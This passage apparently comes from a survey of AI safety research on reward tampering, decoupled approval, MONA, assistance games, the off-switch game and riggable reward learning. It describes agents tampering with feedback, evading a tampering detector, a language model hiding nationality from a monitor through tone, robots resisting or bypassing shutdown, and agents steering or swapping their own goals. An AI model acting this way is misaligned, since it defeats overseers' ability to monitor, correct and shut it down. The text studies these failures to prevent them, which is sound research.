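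### Computing reward from the agent's beliefs

Another remedy is Hibbard's model-based utility function, which computes the reward from what the agent believes about the world. To plan, an agent needs a model that predicts its next observation, and this model keeps an internal summary of what has happened so far. In Hibbard's design, the reward function takes this summary as input instead of the camera image, so images affect the reward only through the agent's beliefs.

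This can work in the gridworld. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all the pictures fall off and the real view returns. A model that predicts future images well must therefore represent where the real diamonds are, even while fakes cover the lens. A reward function that uses the real positions in the model gives no reward for the fakes.

The model's beliefs are difficult to read because the way it stores them can change during training. Suppose the model stores two numbers, and the reward function takes the first as the probability that the floor is clean. When the robot is 90 per cent sure that the floor is clean, the model stores (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The floor and the robot's belief about it are unchanged, but the reward function now gives the most reward when the robot is sure that the floor is dirty.

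A TI-considering agent would foresee this and might resist improvements to its model or alter its reward function to match the new format. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to interfere with the model as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model is private. The link between the world and the agent's beliefs is then stable, so people can in principle learn to interpret it. But if the reward function interprets some beliefs incorrectly, the agent can gain by coming to hold those beliefs.

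The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. Training a model to predict observations does not push it to represent anything that never affects them. Dirt under a rug that nobody lifts changes no future image, so the robot could sweep dirt there and its model could stop representing it. The reward function can reduce this problem by giving reward only when the evidence is clear, which would give the robot a reason to lift the rug, but this works only if the robot has some way of finding out.

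### A reward function that may still be wrong

If the assumptions hold, an agent that judges plans by its current reward function and computes reward from its beliefs has no reason to tamper with the function or its inputs. It still maximises reward in one sense, since it ranks plans with a reward function. But it calculates this reward for the states it predicts, and has no reason to act for the sake of the number it later receives.

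Judging plans by the current reward function does nothing to make that function the right one. The racing boat that circled a lagoon for points never touched its reward function or its sensors. A current-reward-function agent would circle the lagoon too, because its existing function rewards doing so. In the first gridworld, both agents that judged plans by their current function set out to gather rocks, and only a correction from the user could change that. Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

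The analysis also assumes that the agent maximises the stated objective. If a neural network learned some other goal during training, we could predict little about its behaviour from the missing arrows in the diagram.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind soon tested related ideas with neural networks. For *REALab* (2020), they built simulated 3D worlds without a protected reward channel. The program that supplies the feedback encodes each number by setting the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads the number from their positions. The agent can also pick up or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later one.

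In the main task, the agent gathers small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. A standard reinforcement learning agent and an agent trained to imitate a demonstrator both read their feedback from blocks in the environment. The standard agent ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks and carried them off, while the imitation agent gathered apples and left the blocks alone.

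*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a training method in this world. The method builds on Christiano's approval-directed agents, in which a supervisor rates each action, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent tries only to get a high rating for the present step, so it has no reason to prepare for future tampering. It could still grab a block within reach if that raised the rating immediately. To prevent this, the method draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and learns only from the supervisor's rating of the other.

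Suppose the agent picks an apple or grabs a block with equal probability. The supervisor rates the apple at 1 and the block at 0, but grabbing the block adds 10 to whatever rating the agent reads. If the agent asked about the action it took, it would read 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, and training would reinforce grabbing the block. If the action it asks about is drawn separately from the action it takes, the extra 10 points appear half the time whichever action it asks about. The average readings are then 6 for the apple and 5 for the block, so the apple keeps its true lead of 1 point.

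The general proof is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's honest rating of action $k$ in state $s$, let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds, and let $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ be the change in the network that makes action $k$ more likely. Because $c$ depends on the action taken and not on the one asked about, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

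The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. Tampering therefore does not affect the average direction of learning.

In the results below, an episode counts as tampering if the reading was ever more than 10 away from the true feedback. The policy-gradient agents used a version of PPO.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
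| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with rewards it can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Rating single steps produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed much of what remained. The last row suggests that an agent with nothing to gain disturbs the blocks at a baseline rate of about 6 per cent.

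The detector's failure is a good argument for changing incentives. When Uesato and colleagues tried the detector on a separate standard agent, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

Decoupled approval, like current-reward-function optimisation, separates an action from the evaluation that decides whether the agent favours it. It needs a good supervisor, which in the experiment was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. The proof also assumes that no action specifically raises its own rating. A sales assistant that persuaded its supervisor that pushy selling is good would violate this assumption, because the supervisor would then give extra approval when asked about pushy selling. Uesato and colleagues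 consider the assumption too strong for many real settings.

Separating rewards from evaluation may also not be enough for a system with wider aims. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* warns that future models might still manipulate their grades to hide a capability or influence whether they are deployed.

### A later test with language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied the short-sighted part of the method to language models in *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). Training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. A causal influence diagram shows that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

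One test involves tampering with a sensor. An agent in a gridworld earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can nearly double its score by first pushing a box in front of the camera, which lets it get two boxes into the hole. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. Its overseer's estimates came from a policy that already did the task properly. Adding noise to these estimates made the agent less reliable, but even with a lot of noise, looking a few steps further ahead could restore good performance without leading the agent to block the camera.

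In another test, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA didn't signal nationality this way, and scored about as well as possible without knowing it.

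The smuggling came back when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with an actual outcome. They let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used its score as the approval, and the model being trained learned to send its hints to the copy. Approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible before its outcome is known, so the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder.

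## Assistance games, in which only the human knows the goal

In an assistance game, a human and a robot work towards one goal, but only the human knows what it is. The robot gets no ratings from a supervisor, unlike an agent trained with decoupled approval or MONA, and has to infer the goal from what the human does.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea its standard form, often shortened to CIRL. At each step the world is in a state $s$, the human takes an action $a^H$ and the robot takes an action $a^R$. Both players then get the same payoff, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The parameters $\theta$ describe what the human wants, such as how much they prefer paperclips to staples. Chance picks $\theta$ before the first step from a prior that both players know, and only the human sees the result. The best pair of policies maximises

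$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less.

The payoff is called reward, but the robot never observes it, so it has no reward signal to pursue. The robot ranks its policies by how good their effects on the world would be, averaged over its beliefs about $\theta$. Putting a cloth over a cleaning robot's lens changes neither the floor nor what the owner wants, so it doesn't increase the robot's expected payoff. In this sense, the structure of the game rules out reward as a terminal goal.

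The robot could still try to manipulate its evidence, which is the human's behaviour. The unconstrained agent in value reinforcement learning gained from such manipulation, but in an assistance game the robot uses the same model of the human to predict behaviour and to interpret it. A robot that frightened its owner into praising a dirty floor would expect the praise and so learn nothing from it. The robot also cannot change $\theta$, which is fixed before play begins. Dewey's footnote about value learners therefore holds here, provided that the model of the human is right and that the human's wishes do not change.

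### Helping without copying

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. A robot that adopted this function as its own would go wrong at once. For example, if it learned from watching people in the morning that they want coffee, it would want coffee for itself, which is no use to anyone. In CIRL, the robot always aims to do well according to the human's reward function, and what it learns only makes it better at this.

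Copying the human's actions would also leave unused whatever the robot can do better. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. If the human made one of each, a robot that copied this would miss that the human values both about equally and would like 50 of each.

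The human has a reason to teach the robot what $\theta$ is, even at a small loss. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so staples are slightly better. If only the human's own output counted, the best move would be to make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples, and assumes the human was working as if alone, concludes only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's output is then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. By the same arithmetic, one of each is the better signal whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

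So people who understand the robot will not behave as inverse reinforcement learning assumes. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn goals, the robot estimated the goal better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from demonstrations that simply collected the most reward.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a single decision to study whether a robot that is uncertain of the human's goal will let its owner switch it off. The robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. Switching off is worth 0.

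Suppose the robot gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth +2 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −2.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability $e$ | $2(1-e)$ | $-2e$ | $1.2 - 2e$ |

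Deferring to an error-free human is worth 0.8 more than acting, because the human stops the plan exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human decides rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

The robot gains from leaving the switch exposed because the human's decision carries information about the plan's worth. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of the plan's worth, leaving it exposed would be worth $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, and the robot would do better to act at once.

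With a fallible human, deferring beats acting only if $1.2 - 2e > 0.4$, which means $e < 0.4$. More generally, if the robot gives the plan a probability $p$ above one half of being good, deferring is worth $2p - 2e$ and acting is worth $4p - 2$. The robot defers when

$$e < 1 - p,$$

that is, when the human is less likely to be wrong about the plan than the robot is.

Real people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human whose probability $\pi(U)$ of allowing a plan rises smoothly with its value $U$. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its gain from deferring is

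$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{the human overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions closely follow the plan's value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers, centred his 2019 book *Human Compatible* on this approach. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists his three principles: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The first principle keeps reward out of the robot's goal, and the second gives the robot its reason to defer. Russell argues that assistance games could form the core of a method for controlling superintelligent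 AI.

### Deference fades as the robot learns

The best-known objection also follows from the condition $e < 1 - p$. If the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that its plan is good, it will defer only to a human who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Even if the human never errs, deferring is then worth 1.98 and acting 1.96, so the robot would go ahead without deferring if the delay reduced the payoff by 0.05.

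In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a human's preferences from a long series of orders. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human. They regard this as the benefit of such a robot, because one that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. If the human sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with correct models serves the human better by disobeying the bad ones. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't hand control to a toddler who is riding alone.

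This is a good reply if the robot's confidence is justified, but the off switch is meant for cases where the robot is confidently wrong, and the reply doesn't help the owner in those cases.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants defers more but produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the plan another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself.

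The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an agent with the right goal to resist shutdown. In the simple game, a human who can't see what the robot sees has a higher $e$. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore gives the agent separate utilities for safety, including a penalty on moves that permanently remove future options, instead of relying on uncertainty alone to protect the switch.

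### Mistakes the robot doesn't know about

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which the robot ignores a human who is almost always right. In the first, a risky action is worth 2 to the human if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1, while a safe action is worth 1. The two values of $\theta$ are equally likely. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 instead.

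The faulty robot rates the risky action above the safe one whatever $\theta$ is. Even if it listens to the human and updates its beliefs about $\theta$ correctly, it takes the risky action every time. In 5 per cent of cases the human loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases, and the other cases don't make up for this. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the robot is just as sure that it shouldn't shut down.

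Programmers could hard-code the robot to obey the switch. The human then orders the safe action and presses the switch if the robot disobeys, which raises the average to 0.9. But the faulty robot takes a route on which the switch doesn't work if one is available. Carey also tried compensating the robot for the value it loses by shutting down. This worked when avoiding the switch left the robot slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it left the robot slightly better off.

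The theorem about deference is valid, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. One could reply that the robot should also be uncertain about its reward function and everything else that might be wrong. Carey answers that nobody can compute with that much uncertainty, so real systems will use approximations, some of which will contain errors. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no reason to remove.

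Milli and colleagues had already shown that different errors have different effects. Their robot assumes that the human cares about a fixed list of features, each with an unknown weight. If the list includes extra features that don't matter, the robot is more obedient than it would be with the correct list, and still does better than it would by obeying blindly. If the list leaves out features that do matter, the robot obeys too little and can do worse than blind obedience. Misjudging how often the human errs changes what a fully Bayesian robot does, but not what a robot does if it uses the single set of weights that best explains the orders.

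They proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. A robot with the right list of features would nearly always have obeyed, so if it often wouldn't have, the list is missing something and the robot should keep obeying. The test caught missing features in simulation, but Carey describes an error that such a check would miss. Suppose the robot can't tell two actions apart, and always performs the worse one when it means to copy the human. It will appear to predict the human perfectly, but if the better action is shutting down, it will never shut down.

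A mistaken model of the human can do the same damage without any bug. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a human and a robot who each have one block left to add to a small structure. One goal needs both blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the human acts as if alone. It starts with a probability of 0.25 for the first goal, which is the true one, and the human puts a block at the side. That move is certain under the first goal and has a probability of one half under the second, so the robot's probability for the first goal rises to

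$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4.$$

This is still below one half, and the robot puts its block on top. If the human had put a block on top instead, the robot would have been certain of the wrong goal. Whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal, the human cannot prevent the wrong structure.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose fixing this by having the robot treat the human's move as teaching. A human who wanted the second structure, and knew how the robot reasons, would put the block on top. The robot can therefore conclude from a block at the side that the human wants the first structure, however unlikely it had thought that was. The proof covers tasks in which every goal has its own signal and giving that signal doesn't reduce the reward. But if the human isn't teaching, someone who wanted the second structure and happened to start at the side would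 now get the first.

### Who supplies the prior

The robot's designers have to supply its prior over $\theta$, and observation cannot raise the probability of a goal that the prior rules out. In an example from Milli and colleagues, three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on each of two features. Apart from exact ties, any set of weights makes the first or the last action best, so the robot never obeys an order to take the middle one. Carey notes that a wrong prior can produce the same failures as the sign error. Dewey's pool of utility functions also left this task to designers. Assistance games make it easier only by letting them start with a broad family of goals and use the human's behaviour to narrow it down.

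*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a robot unsure which utility function a person has still assumes the person has one. The robot also turns facts about how people behave into a standard for what it should do. Some of this can be repaired within the framework. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* extends the game to humans with limited rationality and options they can't compare, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game in which the human's instruction comes with each act. But all these models assume that what people would want done can be inferred from what they do, and no observation of behaviour can test that assumption.

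### AssistanceZero

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a single-agent planning problem with a hidden state, but such problems are also hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and removed the requirement that the human be rational. Even so, earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

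In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each block that either of them places or removes correctly earns the pair 1 point, and each mistake loses them 1.

PPO produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training it placed most blocks incorrectly, so it learned not to build. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building and placing the blocks itself.

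AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these predictions to look ahead and choose an action.

The method also needs a model of the human for the assistant to practise with. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted well but built too slowly, finishing 71 per cent of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95 per cent for people. The best model combined imitation with planning and finished 91 per cent. Assistants that had practised with the models that only maximised reward were the least helpful, which supports the concern about wrong models of people.

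Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with an assistant that learned by imitating a human expert, as in the early stages of training a chatbot. Both assistants worked with the best human model on houses they hadn't seen.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
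| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. When AssistanceZero had built the walls too high and a player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. It had no rule about corrections, but removed them because a broken block is evidence about the goal.

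Training did use a reward, however. The simulator computed points from each house's plan, and the network learned from those points. The finished assistant needs no reward signal to act, but the argument that reward is absent by construction applies to the ideal solution of the game, which a network trained this way only approximates. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was hard to apply in Minecraft.

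### Language models and learning guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested treating a chat as an assistance game, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the user's hidden task was done. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant on similar lines that needs no extra training. A language model lists what the user might mean and weights each possibility by how well it fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if the estimated improvement outweighs the trouble to the user. In the off-switch example, asking an error-free human improves the outcome by 0.8, so the robot would ask if the trouble to the human were less than 0.8.

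In a test of household tasks with simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, the assistant often concluded that asking first had no benefit. General-purpose reasoning models asked for less clarification the longer they reasoned.

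The assistant can't see how satisfied the user is, so it uses a language model to score each action against each possible intent. The user's answers change the weights on the intents but not the scoring model. If that model is wrong about what would satisfy a given intent, the assistant has much the same problem as Carey's robot with the sign error.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees for repeated games between a human and an assistant. The pair's average payoff per round approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. The 63 per cent guarantee allows the human's wishes to change from round to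 round, but not in response to what happened in earlier rounds.

In this version, the assistant does see the payoff after each round and learns from it. That puts a reward signal back into the game, and the proof assumes the assistant can't alter the number it sees.

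## When the agent can steer what it learns to value

In an assistance game, the human's wishes are set at random before play begins, so the robot can learn them but not change them. When designers let a robot learn from real people, its goal is often whatever the user says it is, and the robot's behaviour affects what the user says. The sandwich drone exploited this when it lured its customer home. Any agent that learns its goal while acting may be able to influence what it learns in the same way, and so give itself a goal that is easy to satisfy.

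Suppose a household robot doesn't know whether its job is washing up or cooking. It would earn 10 points for washing up, which it does well, and 1 point for cooking, which it does badly. The user's answer will settle which job is right. If the robot asks a neutral question, the two answers are equally likely and it expects $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$ points. If it asks whether the user is tired of looking at those filthy plates, the user says yes and the robot gets 10 points. It would ask the leading question even if it lost 4 points by doing so. The robot really will wash the plates, and it hasn't tampered with a sensor or misread any evidence.

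### Motivated value selection

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) analyses how an agent might steer the process by which it learns values. Such an agent already has some values, and they affect which answers it prefers to hear. It might ask the people most likely to give those answers, or wait until people are tired. It might also choose its examples to get the result it prefers. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto someone and to pushing someone in front of the train, so an agent that generalises from simple cases can pick the case that supports the values it prefers. In extreme cases, it might use bribes or threats, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

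The same motive can make an agent avoid asking what it should value. In Armstrong's example, which comes from an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It considers it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths, and has worked out that anyone it asks will say cake. If it asks, it will bake the cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, so it causes three deaths and scores $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. It therefore doesn't ask, which Armstrong compares to plausible deniability.

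If the agent treated the answer as ordinary evidence, it would already believe that cake is the right thing to value, because it knows the answer will be "cake". Armstrong proposes requiring beliefs about values to work the same way, so that no action changes them on average. He calls this "conservation of expected ethics", and Everitt and Hutter's constraint on reward learners ensures a version of it.

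A rule can look like learning without having this property. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes someone predicting which side of a coin will be showing in two hours, who may handle the coin in one hour. They start with a probability of one half for heads, then update on the side they last saw. They have a prior and an update rule, but they can also turn the coin over before putting it back. The user's answer in the household example is much like this coin.

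### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines these ideas exactly. A learning process $\rho$ is any rule that takes a complete history $h$ of actions and observations and returns a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ for each candidate reward function $R$. This probability corresponds to $P_2$ in Dewey's formula, and the agent scores plans as Dewey's value learner does. The agent's policy $\pi$ affects which histories are likely, and the history determines how probable each reward function is. The agent can therefore raise its expected score by doing well on a probable reward function or by making an easier one more probable.

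A learning process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with,

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, starting from any partial history $h_m$. Otherwise it is riggable. The household robot's learning is riggable, because a neutral question leads to an even mixture of the two reward functions and a leading question leads to washing up alone.

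Uninfluenceable learning has to meet a stronger condition, which is that the agent learns its goal only by learning facts about its environment. Let $\mu$ be a possible environment, and let $\eta$ be a fixed rule that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment. The process is uninfluenceable if some $\eta$ satisfies

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

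The agent's actions can change how much it learns about $\mu$, but they don't appear in $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent's expected later belief about its environment equals its current belief, whatever it plans to do.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent which career to choose and treats the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1. The same learning rule falls into different classes depending on what the child expects the parents to say.

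| What the child expects | Class | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with banker and doctor equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since both reveal the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Settles the career whenever the parents disagree |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Settles the career, and the child knows how |

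In the middle case, each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, so the child can't shift the average by choosing which parent to ask. But in one possible world, the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. If the child were only discovering a fact about that world, asking the mother would show that banking was right, and asking the father would show that medicine was right. These can't both be true, so no rule $\eta$ fits.

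This gap can be enough for an agent to reverse its goal. In another example from the same paper, a coin toss determines whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its reward function gives 1 point if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. The reward function for a white win has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

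Armstrong had found the same weakness in 2015 and proposed a stricter condition, which requires the agent's expected beliefs about its goal to stay fixed both overall and given any fact. This forbids the swap, because if the coin lands heads, swapping changes the probability that white should win from 1 to 0. But he didn't know how to design an agent that met the condition, and wondered whether it was too strong to be useful.

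Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a larger set of possible environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history. Two agents with the same average reward functions have the same best policies. The chess agent therefore has an uninfluenceable counterpart that also loses on purpose. The construction relies on odd goals. For example, if both of the child's independent parents would say banker, the constructed goal is one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's.

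### Paying to learn the easier goal

A riggable process can make an agent do worse by every goal it might have. Suppose a child's mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function. The child asks the mother and becomes a banker for $10 - 1 = 9$ points, because asking the father would lead to only 1 point.

Apart from the penalty, each reward function in this example gives the same number of points whichever parent the child asks. The banker's function gives 9 points for asking the mother instead of 10 for asking the father, and the doctor's gives 0 instead of 1. The child accepts a certain loss of one point under both functions in order to be judged by the one that gives more points. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to such a sacrifice. Every riggable process would lead to one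 if the designers kept its structure but suitably changed which reward functions its evidence pointed to.

### What the user would have said

One way to stop an agent from steering its goal is to base the goal on something that would have happened without the agent's influence. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. If an agent has to maximise a reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change the contents. If someone will fill the envelope in an hour, the agent can put in its own note first. But if the goal is the function that someone would have put there had nobody switched the agent on, forging a note is pointless, because the forgery isn't evidence of what the person would have written.

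The general method starts with a fixed policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, which designers choose because it has little influence on the user. The agent's goal is whatever the original learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi^{\text{safe}}, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

The result depends on the environment and on a policy the agent didn't choose, so it is uninfluenceable even if $\rho$ was riggable. For the household robot, the safe policy might be to ask the neutral question and wait. A leading question would then tell the robot nothing about its goal. Suppose washing up is worth nothing to a user who wants cooking. Washing up without asking then earns 5 points on average, while asking neutrally and acting on the answer earns 5.5.

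Armstrong and colleagues compared standard and counterfactual Q-learning agents in a small gridworld. Money is one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The agent loses 0.1 points per step. The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks, and stays evenly split between the careers if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent's safe policy is to walk to the mother, so its goal is the career she would name if it followed that policy.

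| What the agent knows beforehand | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's score by its own reckoning | Standard agent's score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
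| Parents agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say banker, the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent has to ask first, even though it could have predicted the answer, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. When both parents are certain to say doctor, the counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope, while the standard agent avoids asking and takes the money. The experiment treats the mother's answer as correct, and the counterfactual agent's goal is to follow that same answer. The results therefore show how the failures arise, but they are not evidence that designers can choose a good safe policy.

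A counterfactual agent has to predict what would happen in a world that never occurs, which Everitt and colleagues note can take a lot of computation. The agent also has to learn how the user's feedback depends on events, and that relationship must be the same under the safe policy as in the real world. In their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, for instance, the agent can work out that a visit to the user would have led to a reward for diamonds.

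Such an agent may also ignore a real correction. Suppose the household robot chips a glass and the user tells it to leave the glasses alone. Under the safe policy, the robot would have stood still and the user would have had no reason to mention glasses. The robot can treat the complaint as evidence of what the user would have wanted, but it has no reason to obey it as an instruction. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to settle a lot before they switch the agent on.

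Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent is indifferent to changes in its learning process, just as their TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to changes in its reward function. If counterfactual learning causes problems, the user can then replace it with a process that returns the reward function currently running.

Armstrong's 2015 paper has a different remedy, which accepts real corrections and pays the agent for them. When the agent switches from utility function $u$ to $v$, its new objective is

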